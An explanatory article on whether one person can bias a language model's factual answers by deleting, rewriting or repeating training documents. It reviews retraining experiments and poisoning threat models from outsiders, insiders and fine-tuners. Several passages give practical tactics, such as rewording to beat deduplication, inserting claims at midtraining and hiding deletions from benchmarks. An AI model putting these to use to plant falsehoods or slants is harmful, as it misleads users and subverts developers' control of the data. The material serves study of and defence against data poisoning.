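# Whether one person can bias a language model's facts by deleting or over-weighting training data

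## Who can change the training data, and how a fact gets into a model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. It gets most of its knowledge of the world from existing text. Developers gather trillions of words from web pages, books, code and encyclopaedia articles, then adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that text well. The model learns the capital of France from the many documents that state or assume it, not from someone entering it by hand. Whoever decides which documents to include, and how often, therefore has some influence over the model's output.

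*Data curation* is choosing, filtering, removing and weighting documents, which every developer does. *Data poisoning* is adding or altering training data to change a model's behaviour without the developer's consent. Dropping every article about a scandal could be either, depending on who does it and who agreed to it. How much it would change the model's answers depends on how the model is trained.

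### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, while 0.01 gives 4.6. The program changes the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process across the whole corpus.

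The same opening words often lead to different continuations. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) uses the example of "The United", which might continue with "States" in one document and "Kingdom" in another. Suppose a fraction q of the occurrences continue with "States", and the model gives that word probability p. Lumping all other continuations together, the average penalty is

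$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives p = q. The cheapest prediction is the observed frequency. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, writes the general rule as a ratio of counts:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{context, then that token})}{\text{count}(\text{context})}$$

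The penalty does not measure truth. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) treats matching the exact frequencies as the best possible outcome, which real training does not reach because data, optimisation and the model's capacity are limited.

### Where text drops out and where it repeats

Few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, so *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient guide to the order of events in training.

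A model can't learn from text that no one collects, so leaving out a website during collection has the same effect as deleting it from the training data. Filtering then deliberately removes a great deal of what was collected. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) lists quick rules and trained classifiers that discard spam, repetitive pages and text in the wrong language. The pipeline in *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also scores documents by how well a small language model predicts them, and it runs a quality classifier trained on positive and negative examples, so whoever picks those examples influences which documents are kept.

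Both pipelines also remove duplicates, including near-duplicates. Someone trying to push a claim by repetition therefore has a better chance with a thousand rewordings than with a thousand copies of one page, which may be reduced to a single copy. *Decouple Searching from Training* exempts small datasets of confirmed high quality from this step, so a person who can get a dataset exempted can keep its repeats.

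The next step is to set the sampling weights, which determine how often the model sees each source. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish their pool of cleaned text (9 trillion tokens) from the mix that the model trains on (5.9 trillion), and note that a mix may repeat parts of the pool. The Ruyi2 developers increase the model's exposure to data they consider verified and valuable. *Over-weighting*, showing a model chosen documents or claims more often than they occur in the source text, is therefore routine, and someone doing it to bias the model would use the same setting.

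Many developers then add a short stage of *midtraining* on a smaller, more select mix, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens. A million tokens of text make up one part in 5.9 million of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix but one part in 100,000 of the midtraining mix, a share 59 times as large. Some sources are used in both stages, so an edit to one of them can reach the model twice. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the earlier OLMo 2 models were trained on Wikipedia and a collection of academic papers in pretraining, and on the same unmodified data in midtraining.

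*Post-training* turns the resulting model into an assistant. The Olmo 3 team trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. A person can also drop, repeat or write examples at this stage, but the datasets are smaller and easier to inspect. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often verify their post-training data by hand, while pretraining data is so large that parts of it can't be verified.

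*Retrieval* happens after training. When a user asks a question, the product looks up web pages or documents and places them in the prompt, the text the model reads before answering. A false page can change the answer within hours of going online without changing the model's weights, and its effect ends when the page disappears. A claim learned in training stays in the model until someone trains the model further or replaces it, even if the author deletes the page the next day. One wrong answer from a chatbot with web search isn't enough to tell whether the claim came from training or retrieval.

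### Four people with different powers

The outsider publishes text and hopes that developers collect it. They can repeat a claim in many places and many wordings, but they can delete very little. They can take down their own pages, or cut a sentence from a Wikipedia article before a developer copies the site, but other people's pages stay up. Zhang and colleagues model the outsider as someone who can insert documents up to a fixed fraction of the corpus, but who controls neither the order in which the model trains on them nor post-training. To judge what fraction is realistic, they start from an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia through well-timed edits. Wikipedia supplies 4.3% of the pretraining data for the original OLMo models, so they arrive at up to 0.27% of the whole. Someone who wants to change a single fact needs far less text, because what matters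 is their share of the documents about that fact.

An employee with access to the data pipeline can delete at scale. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps as a research method, and assumes access that such an employee might have. It represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital city, Paris). The researchers choose facts the model has learned, find the training documents that match them, edit or replace those documents, and retrain from a saved copy of the model to see what changes. The match usually relies on *co-occurrence*, the appearance of subject and object in the same document. This also catches irrelevant documents, since many pages mention Paris and France without saying that one is the capital of the other, but searching for terms is almost the only practical method across billions of documents. The employee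 can also raise the sampling weight of a source, or add new documents after the filters have run.

Removing a document from the dataset after a training run has ended does not change the finished weights. For the removal to have any effect, somebody has to pay for another run. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and they put the cost at $2.75 million.

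An owner can order that run. Owners can have staff delete, repeat or add anything the employee could, and they can also decide which sources the company licenses, how post-training graders judge answers, and which standing instructions or retrieved pages go into the prompt. But they depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people may refuse, leak the orders or do the job badly.

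The last position is that of someone who downloads a model with open weights and fine-tunes it. *Fine-tuning* is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The user controls this dataset completely, so they can add false documents, repeat them as often as they like and leave out every correction. They can't change the original pretraining text, so they have to use further training to override any fact the model learned from it. Olmo 3 is a partial exception because its developers released the data along with the weights, so a user with enough money could alter the data and retrain the model from scratch. Either way, the change affects only the user's own copy and the people they persuade to use it.

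### What a biased answer is

If a model assigns probabilities to two rival answers to the same question, A and B, then A's share is p(A) divided by p(A) + p(B). The bias that somebody introduces is the change in that share compared with the same model trained on unaltered data. Zhang and colleagues use a cruder test. They check whether a model gives a higher probability to the statement that HP printers use ink more efficiently than Epson printers or to the reverse, and compare poisoned models with clean ones across many such pairs. Their yes-or-no score misses a shift from 1% to 40% but counts a shift from 49% to 51% as a full success. Users may encounter the same threshold, because a product that always returns the likelier of two answers would never give the false one when its share is 40% and would always give it at 60%.

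Three outcomes are easy to confuse. A model may be *ignorant*, favoring no particular claim. It may give a particular *false answer*. Or it may show a *slant* on a disputed question, where there is no agreed truth to measure against.

A model that hasn't learned a fact may give a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Extending a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), they argue that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Deleting documents makes more facts this rare. But the resulting errors are spread over many dates, so a person who wants the model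 to give one particular wrong date must also make sure that date appears in the data.

A slant can only be measured against the unaltered model, which has its own slant from whatever was on the web. No neutral starting answer exists for a question like "Which printers are more reliable?" An experimenter can therefore show that someone changed the answer without showing that the original answer was right.

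### Counting mentions

If a model reproduced the frequencies in its data exactly, its answers on a contested fact would follow from four numbers. Let T be the number of true mentions in the source text, d the fraction of them that somebody deletes, F the number of false mentions, and w the weight on the false ones, so that w = 5 means the model sees each of them five times. Then

$$\text{share of false answers} = \frac{wF}{wF + (1-d)\,T}$$

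| True mentions (T) | False mentions (F) | Fraction deleted (d) | Weight (w) | Share of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 / 10,100 = 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.95 | 1 | 100 / 600 = 17% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.95 | 5 | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 / 120 = 83% |

The odds of a false answer are wF to (1 − d)T, where F and T are the numbers of false and true mentions, w is the weight on the false ones, and d is the fraction of true ones deleted. Deleting 95% of the true mentions multiplies the odds by 20, and weighting the false ones fivefold multiplies them by 5. Together they raise odds of 1 to 100 to even odds. Most of the effect of deletion comes from removing the last few true mentions. Removing half of them only doubles the odds, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies the odds by another 5, so an employee whose search misses one document in ten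 loses most of the possible effect.

If a fact has only 20 true mentions in the training data, nobody needs to delete them to bias the model. An outsider can publish a hundred false pages, which would far outnumber the true mentions. By this reasoning, an outsider has much more influence over what a model learns about a minor local official or a new product than over a widely repeated fact like the capital of France.

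All of this is a rough first approximation. Izzo tested the counting rule directly on Pythia, a family of research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and a public training corpus. For about 20% of a sample that mixed rare and common strings, the model's probabilities matched the counts almost perfectly. They matched badly for strings that occurred only once or twice and, more surprisingly, for some very frequent strings with a wide range of continuations. A choice between two answers involves a narrower range, which is mildly encouraging for the formula.

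String counts are still a poor measure of how often a fact is mentioned. Strings of twenty or more tokens seldom recur, so a model answering a newly worded question has to use what it learned from other wordings of the fact. The variety of wordings therefore matters as well as the number of mentions. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) worded each claim in five ways because earlier work had found that varied phrasing helps a model memorise.

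Their experiments concern the reliability of sources. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on invented biographies in which two conflicting versions of a person's life appeared equally often. A model that only counted how often each version appeared would favour neither. In 60.7% of tests, the model gave a higher probability to the version written in newspaper style than to the one written in social media style, and it showed a similar preference for correct spelling over poor spelling. The models also came to favour sources whose other claims agreed with most of the data. In the formula, these preferences would act like a change in w that nobody chose, and a forger could exploit the preference for newspaper style by imitating it.

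Correct answers may have a small advantage in training, at least over errors that follow no pattern. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that came with both correct and incorrect solutions. With one, two and four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one should hold 50%, 33% and 20% of the probability by count alone. It held 56%, 45% and 36%. When a single false rule produced all the errors, the advantage mostly vanished and the share stayed close to 50%, although one false rule of a different design was an exception. The paper is a single-author preprint on synthetic text, so its results deserve some caution. But planted claims are usually consistent, so if the results carry over to ordinary facts, the formula would describe planted claims better than it describes honest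 mistakes.

The formula also describes a model just after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements showing that GPT-4's stated probabilities tracked its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. They also note that post-training reduces some common misconceptions.

Inference from related facts is harder to quantify. A model never trained on the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" may still be trained on documents about the French parliament, the ministries and the embassies, all in Paris. None of those documents counts towards T, and an employee who searches for the plain statement will miss many of them. Nadkarni and colleagues altered the documents they had matched to a set of facts, retrained the model, and found that those documents did not fully account for the model's knowledge.

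## Deleting a fact: experiments that retrain without the relevant documents

The cleanest test of deletion is to train a model twice, once on the original text and once without the documents that support a fact, and compare the answers. Training a large model twice costs too much for most researchers, so they have instead retrained for a short stretch, trained small models, or deleted facts from one language but not another. All of these shortcuts leave the model some other way to learn the fact. Even so, the results consistently show that removing the documents that plainly state a fact makes the model less likely to give it but seldom erases it.

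### Swapping out documents early in training

Nadkarni and colleagues retrained two sizes of OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on altered data. They took facts from ParaRel, a public test set with entries such as "Ottawa is the capital city of Canada", and looked for ones the model had just learned. A fact counted as just learned at a saved copy of the model if that copy and every later one up to a cut-off answered correctly, and every earlier copy answered wrongly. This rule excludes most lucky guesses.

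They then searched the stretch of training text just before that point for documents containing both the subject and the object, and swapped each match for an unrelated document from the next stretch. More than 96% of the replacements had as many tokens as the original, so the rest of the data stayed in the same place and order. They retrained from the copy of each model saved at the start of the stretch, for 500 weight updates on the smaller model and 150 on the larger, and tested the facts again. They ran each version five times because identical data produces slightly different models when many processors share the work.

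The matching documents made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the batch, depending on the model and the stretch of training. Replacing them lowered accuracy on the target facts, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. So the model was learning much of what it knew from other documents in the batch, or had already learned it from earlier text. The researchers then replaced every document that named either the subject or the object, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents. This stopped the model from learning the target facts at all, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

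The larger figures overstate how destructive deletion has to be. The researchers targeted between 62 and 362 facts at a time, and many had a country as the answer. One test entry places Mezhdurechensky District in Russia, and removing a fact like that by this method means replacing every document that mentions Russia. An employee who wanted to hide the district's location could delete only the documents that name the district.

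In a supplementary run, the replacement documents expressed the same kind of relation between other names, such as other countries and their capitals. Accuracy fell about as much as it had with unrelated documents, which suggests that the model had not learned the link between the two particular names but still had a general idea of what a capital is. Conversely, bringing co-occurrence documents forward from the next stretch made the model learn facts sooner, though it still missed some.

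Many questions, such as "What do herpetologists study?", don't contain two names to search for. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues ranked documents by how well their words matched the question and its answer, and replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question. They used three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and two sets of school science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ.

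| Model | Test | Questions | Documents replaced | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, altered data | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MMLU | 160 | 10.2% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B | OpenBookQA | 47 | 3.8% | 88.7% | 70.2% | 27.6% |
| 1B | SciQ | 424 | 15.4% | 89.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| 7B | MMLU | 77 | 10.0% | 84.8% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| 7B | OpenBookQA | 50 | 6.6% | 78.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% |
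| 7B | SciQ | 353 | 21.3% | 80.6% | 50.6% | 25.0% |

The accuracies on original data are high because the researchers used only questions that the model had just learned to answer, not the full tests. The 7B model lost 38 points on its MMLU questions, about two thirds of its margin over the baseline, while the 1B model lost less than a quarter of its margin on the same test. Removing documents found by a search that compared meanings instead of words lowered accuracy less in every case. Exploratory runs that removed 2,000 documents per question gave nearly the same results as removing 1,000, so the remaining knowledge probably didn't come from the next thousand matches.

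These experiments cover a short, early stretch of training, between updates 1,000 and 3,150. The model may already have learned part of a fact from earlier text, in which case the experiments understate the effect of deleting the fact completely. But training normally continues long afterwards, and a model that missed a fact at update 2,150 could learn it from later data. To keep the fact out of a finished model, an employee would have to remove it from every later batch as well.

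### Deleting facts from one language

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, deleted facts from a whole corpus, though only in Persian. They started with an English model of 572 million parameters and gave it *continued pretraining*, or further next-token training on new text, using 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web pages. They mixed in about 12% as much English text and code so the model would keep its English knowledge.

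The test covered 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. For each one, the model chose between the right answer and four wrong ones that the researchers designed to be tempting. If the answer was a capital city, the wrong options included the largest other city in that country and the capitals of neighbouring countries. Random guessing would score 20%, but the researchers treat 26.0% as the floor, which is what the English model scored in Persian before any Persian training.

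| Persian training text | Text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None (the English model) | – | 26.0% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% |
| No sentences with both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| No sentences that name the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences removed, none of them naming a subject or object | 7.79% | 47.2% |

Training on the full corpus raised accuracy 20.6 points above the floor. Deleting the sentences that mentioned a fact's subject and object together removed about a third of that gain, and deleting every sentence that named the subject removed about two thirds. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text did no harm, so the loss came from the missing facts rather than the smaller corpus. The model is small and got fewer than half of the answers right even with the full corpus, so these proportions may not hold for larger models.

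The model retained some of the deleted facts. It answered 51.6% of questions correctly in English after the strictest deletion, compared with 52.6% when trained on the full Persian corpus. Some of this knowledge carried over to Persian. The model got 39.9% of facts right in Persian if it had them right in English, and 24.4% if it had them wrong. The original English model showed almost no difference (27.5% and 24.1%), so the gap isn't just because some facts are easier than others.

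Someone who deletes an embarrassing fact from the Persian data would therefore get a model that often fails to give it in Persian but still gives it in English. How often the model can still give a deleted fact in Persian depends on how well known the subject is in English. The internationally known subjects in the test had a median of 196,000 mentions in the English corpus, compared with 284 for subjects from Iran and the Persian-speaking world. With every Persian mention removed, the model could still give in Persian 41.5% of the facts it could give in English about the first group, and 25.0% of those about the second. The second percentage is based on only about 24 facts, but it makes sense that deletion in one language would work best on people who are rarely written about in another.

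### A corpus without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to remove nearly all facts about named things at once. They used a name-detection program to replace the names of people, places, organisations, products, events, laws and several other categories with placeholders such as PERSON184. They did this first in 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news articles, and later in corpora of up to 20 billion tokens. A name kept the same placeholder throughout a document, so the text still made sense, but that placeholder wouldn't identify the same person in other documents. They left dates and numbers in. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the altered text.

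On LAMA, a test of simple facts, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the original text answered 40.3% of the questions correctly without a supporting passage, while its counterpart trained on text without names answered 3.8%. When given a passage containing the answer, the model trained without names did slightly better than the ordinary one, 49.8% to 46.8%. A smaller pair scored about the same on a general set of language tasks (65.8% without names, 64.4% with them). The models trained without names had learned to read and use English text but had learned very few facts about particular people and places.

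The fall to 3.8% is partly an artefact of the test. The researchers normally replaced the names in the questions too, and no model could work out where someone called PERSON74 was born. They list the same low average, 2.9%, for a version that kept real names in the questions, but they discuss only its results on other tasks. It is safer to conclude that removing names greatly reduces recall than to rely on the exact size of the fall.

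Partial removal had a weaker effect. Average accuracy on questions without a passage fell from 34.1% to 20.9% with half of the detected names replaced, to 9.0% with three quarters replaced, and to 2.9% with all of them replaced. If the program picked names independently at random, replacing half of them would change at least one name in about 75% of the sentences linking two names, and replacing three quarters would do so in about 94%. The model lost about two fifths of its accuracy in the first case and about three quarters in the second. This fits the earlier calculation, in which most of the effect of deletion came from removing the last few mentions.

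Cohen and colleagues also took a model already trained on ordinary text and trained it further on text without names. Its accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. Removing a fact from later training data does little to a model that has already learned it, so an employee who controls only the final stages of training would have to do something more active than delete documents.

### How facts survive

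Searches for names miss a lot of text. A document may call someone by a surname, a nickname, a job title or just "she", and a misspelled name won't match either. Oji and colleagues listed several written forms for each subject and object, because Persian often allows more than one spelling. They also had to list every correct answer, because the model could still have learned Stephen Hawking's field if they had removed sentences linking him to cosmology but not to physics. Cohen and colleagues checked 50 documents by hand and estimated that their program had missed 10% to 13% of names. The program also couldn't catch descriptions, such as a sentence saying that the 44th president of the world's most powerful country was born on an island.

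*LMEnt* (2025) describes an index of Wikipedia that uses links and pronoun references to identify the person or thing a passage is about. The index finds relevant passages more reliably than string matching does. An employee with a similar index could delete more of the passages about a fact, although web pages lack the consistent links that make Wikipedia easy to index.

A fact can also survive deletion when it is spread over two sentences. A biography might name Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that he died in Princeton. Deleting only the sentences that contain both "Einstein" and "Princeton" leaves this passage untouched. Oji and colleagues suspect that this is why their first deletion did so little. They tested the model in Persian on facts it got wrong in English, which it presumably hadn't learned from English text. After the first deletion, it still answered 30.1% of these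 questions correctly. When they deleted every sentence naming the subject, the figure dropped to 24.4%, almost exactly the level of the model with no Persian training.

A model can sometimes predict a fact from related documents even if no document states it. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tested a model on facts that appeared in only one Wikipedia article, which had been left out of its training data. For some of these facts, the model still gave the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. The researchers suggest that it inferred these facts from general knowledge or from a similar article. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study by Christoph and colleagues, in which models recalled facts whose subject and object never appeared together in any matched text. Christoph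 and colleagues attributed this to related facts and to some answers being likely in general.

An employee trying to delete a fact can catch missed spellings by searching for more variants, and can remove links that span several sentences by deleting whole documents. To catch translations, the employee has to search in every language the model trains on. It is hardest to stop the model from inferring the fact, because the employee would have to delete true, harmless facts about other things.

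### What else the model loses

Removing every document that a search matches also removes many that don't contain the fact. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge samples of the documents their searches matched. Depending on the test and the search method, only 9.8% to 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question. These percentages are rough, because the researchers agreed only moderately with GPT-5 when they checked some of its judgements by hand. They also note that Kandpal and colleagues had to drop 30% of a pretraining dataset to remove the co-occurrences for one set of questions.

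The damage is mainly to other facts about the same subject. If an employee removes every sentence about a politician to hide one conviction, the model also won't learn the politician's party, career or date of birth. Partly for this reason, Oji and colleagues chose facts with different subjects, since deleting a name that appeared in many of them would have removed a lot of unrelated material. They also left out the most common names. Removing just Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft would have deleted about 6% of all the Persian text.

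Ghosal and colleagues found that a model retrained without an article kept most of its knowledge of facts that also appeared in other articles. Two methods that instead altered a finished model's weights to make it forget the article damaged related knowledge about as fast as knowledge of the article itself. Retraining does less damage to related knowledge, but it is slower and more expensive.

That makes a deletion hard to notice with standard tests. A model can lose everything about one person and keep its scores in reading, science and general knowledge. Asking about that person directly would reveal the gap, especially if the person is well known. An employee might try to disguise it by keeping the name in harmless sentences. Oji and colleagues tried something like this for a different purpose, replacing each sentence about a subject with a neutral one that used the same name. Compared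 with plain deletion, accuracy was lower when the model had to complete a statement (28.0% against 32.4%) but slightly higher when it had to answer a question, so the neutral sentences didn't clearly make the deletion easier or harder to hide.

### Ignorance and chosen falsehoods

Deletion is much better suited to hiding a fact than to replacing it with a particular false one. Under the counting formula, a false answer that never appears in the training text has a share of zero as long as any true mention remains. If someone deletes every true mention, the formula becomes 0/0 and gives no prediction. The model then has to fall back on whatever is usual in similar cases.

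Oji and colleagues' results suggest how these default guesses work. After they removed all Persian mentions of the subjects, accuracy was 32.4% when the wrong options were similar to the right one, but 42.4% when they drew the wrong options at random from other facts of the same kind. They attribute the difference to cues such as names. A Persian name makes an Iranian city a more likely birthplace than Tokyo, which helps rule out random options but not choose between Shiraz and Isfahan. None of these experiments measured whether errors after deletion concentrate on one wrong answer, so what follows is partly reasoning from the formula.

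Suppose 20 documents mention a deputy mayor's birthplace. An employee could plausibly find and delete them all. A model trained without them would probably name a large city in the region that the deputy mayor's name suggests, or give different answers on different attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Deletion would hardly help an employee who wanted the model to name one particular village.

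But deletion is enough if the employee is content with the model's default guess. The deputy mayor may have been born abroad and prefer people to assume otherwise. Or the deleted fact may be a fraud conviction. If someone asks whether the deputy mayor has a criminal record, a model trained without reports of the conviction would probably say that it knows of none, or say no, because most officials have none. This is the most useful thing deletion can do for someone protecting their reputation, and it requires no false sentences in the training data.

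A famous fact is much harder to remove. Oji and colleagues' test included 25 questions asking which country a city is the capital of. The model trained on the full Persian corpus answered 96% of them correctly, and after they deleted every Persian sentence naming the city, it still answered 48% correctly. Deleting the English text too would presumably have lowered this further, but for a city like Paris that would mean removing a noticeable part of the corpus and most of what the model could learn about France. There is also no common false answer to replace the correct one. If 100 training documents name the wrong capital and 10,000 name the right one, deleting 90% of the correct documents raises the share that are wrong from 1% to 9%.

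The same effort does far more in a real dispute, where the rival claim is already in the data. Imagine that 600 documents credit one engineer with an invention and 400 credit another. The counting formula predicts that the model will name the first engineer in 60% of its answers. Even if a search misses one in ten of the documents crediting the second engineer, deleting the rest leaves 600 against 40 and raises the first engineer's share to 94%. In practice, many documents about a dispute present both sides, so deleting every page that credits the second engineer would also remove some support for the first. An employee might do better to cut individual sentences.

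None of these experiments removed one side of a real dispute and retrained the model. The closest is another part of Nadkarni and colleagues' work, on gender stereotypes. They tested OLMo 2 on sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", asking which of the two people the pronoun refers to. They selected sentence pairs where the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the job and wrong when it didn't. In training documents that mentioned those jobs, they then changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender and retrained briefly. The edits changed 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but at most 0.7% of the tokens. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of sentence narrowed in both models, for jobs associated with men and for those associated with women. So very small edits that changed the balance between two alternatives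 in the data shifted the models' answers.

However, changing "he" to "she" adds a mention to one side as it removes one from the other, which makes it stronger than deletion. If there are T true mentions and F false ones, and somebody rewrites a fraction d of the true ones to state the false claim, the counting rule gives a false share of

$$\frac{F + dT}{F + T}$$

With 10,000 true mentions, 100 false ones and 95% of the true ones rewritten to state the falsehood, false mentions make up 9,600 of 10,100, or 95%. Deleting the same documents would give 17%. If there were no false mentions originally, rewriting would still give 95%, but deletion would give 0%. Anyone with enough access to delete documents can usually edit them too, so someone who wants to plant a particular falsehood has little reason to delete rather than edit. The main reason would be fear of discovery, because a colleague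 could find the false text in edited documents, while deletion leaves only a gap.

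## Over-weighting a fact: frequency counts and controlled repetition

Repeating a claim takes less access to the training data than deleting one, since even an outsider can publish reworded copies. Experiments confirm that repetition makes a claim more likely to appear in answers, but not at the fixed rate that the counting formula implies. A model can learn almost nothing or nearly everything from the same number of mentions, depending on how varied the wording is, how late in training the mentions come and how large the model is.

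### Counting the documents behind an answer

Much of the early evidence came from counting how often facts appear in training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A program linked each name to a database entry, so that different names for the same person or place counted together. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text this way took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

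In tests of models with public training data, the largest version of BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 relevant documents existed and more than 55% when there were 10,000. A thousandfold increase in documents slightly more than doubled its accuracy. These models are old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but they show that the counting formula, which compares rival claims, ignores the possibility that the model has learned neither. If ten documents state a fact and none contradicts it, the formula gives a false share of zero, which implies that the model should always be right.

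A correlation like this can't show that the extra documents caused the extra accuracy. Well-documented facts also come with more wordings and more related facts, and the questions about them might be easier. Kandpal and colleagues tested the last possibility by measuring how well people answered the questions when given supporting text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The document counts were also noisy. Of 300 documents checked by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

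To test for a cause, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and then trained it again without the relevant documents for 100 questions in each frequency band. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had started with many relevant documents and hardly changed on those with few, most of which the original model had already gotten wrong. Nadkarni and colleagues count a measurable change after a controlled edit as evidence of a cause, even if other causes remain, and the retraining meets that standard. But the researchers removed all of the matched documents for each fact, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of increasing a fact's mentions from 100 to 1,000.

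The counts agreed closely across five corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A subject that is obscure in one developer's data is probably obscure in another's, so an outsider who writes a lot about it may influence several companies' models.

### How an exposure fades

Researchers have to insert mentions into the training data to measure the effect of each one. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, continued training saved copies of OLMo on its original data and added 120 descriptions of invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted 40 of the descriptions word for word ten times, once every 100 updates. They inserted another 40 on the same schedule but paraphrased them each time, and inserted the last 40 only once. Each update used about 4 million tokens, so ordinary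 text far outweighed the inserted passages.

The researchers tracked the probability of the correct ending for three kinds of sentence: some copied from the description, some reworded, and some that required combining several statements. The probability jumped after each exposure and then fell until the next one. Copied sentences gained the most, and those that required combining statements gained the least. The model usually kept part of each gain, so the gains added up.

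The fading followed a simple rule. Let R(t) be the fraction of the peak gain, measured in log probability, that remains t updates after the peak. Then

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model midway through pretraining, a was 0.25 for exact repetition and 0.21 for paraphrase when tested with the copied sentences. With exact repetition, the model therefore lost about a quarter of its peak gain between 10 and 100 updates after the peak and another quarter between 100 and 1,000, so the gain fades quickly at first and then very slowly.

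Chang and colleagues extended these lines to estimate when the gain would disappear completely. For reworded sentences, their estimates for the 7B model range from about 70 billion to 300 billion further tokens. These are extrapolations, because they tracked the fading for only about 6 billion tokens. They suggest that a fact which comes up less often than this will never accumulate enough probability to appear in answers, however long training lasts. Over a run as long as Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, a claim would need between 20 and 85 evenly spaced exposures just to keep from fading away. This estimate is crude, since it applies one model's forgetting rate to another model's training run.

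An employee can limit this fading by adding the claim to the short midtraining stage, just before post-training begins.

Batch size also affects the result, and someone fine-tuning a downloaded model usually processes far less text per update. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, each exposure raised the probabilities more, but they estimated that the gain would disappear sooner, after 2.5 billion to 8 billion tokens for reworded sentences.

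Exact copies and paraphrases each had advantages, although the usual advice is to vary the wording. Exact copies raised the probabilities more at each exposure, even for reworded sentences, but their gains faded faster, and the two methods were about level by update 2,000. The model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on copied ones when trained on paraphrases, but the gap was wider when it was trained on exact copies. Chang and colleagues think this wider gap would make a model more inclined to recite the passage than to apply the fact elsewhere.

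The researchers also found that the 7B model gained more from an exposure to an invented fact than the 1B model, but that a model late in pretraining gained about as much as an earlier version of itself. However, nothing in the training data contradicted these facts, and they measured probabilities, not the answers the models would have written.

### Memorised but unusable

A language model can be much better at reciting a passage than at answering questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

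| Training text for each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

A model trained on one biography per person could predict the details in that text almost perfectly, but it usually couldn't answer questions about them. A larger model and 1,350 passes through the biographies didn't help. Most of the few correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the person's name in the biographies.

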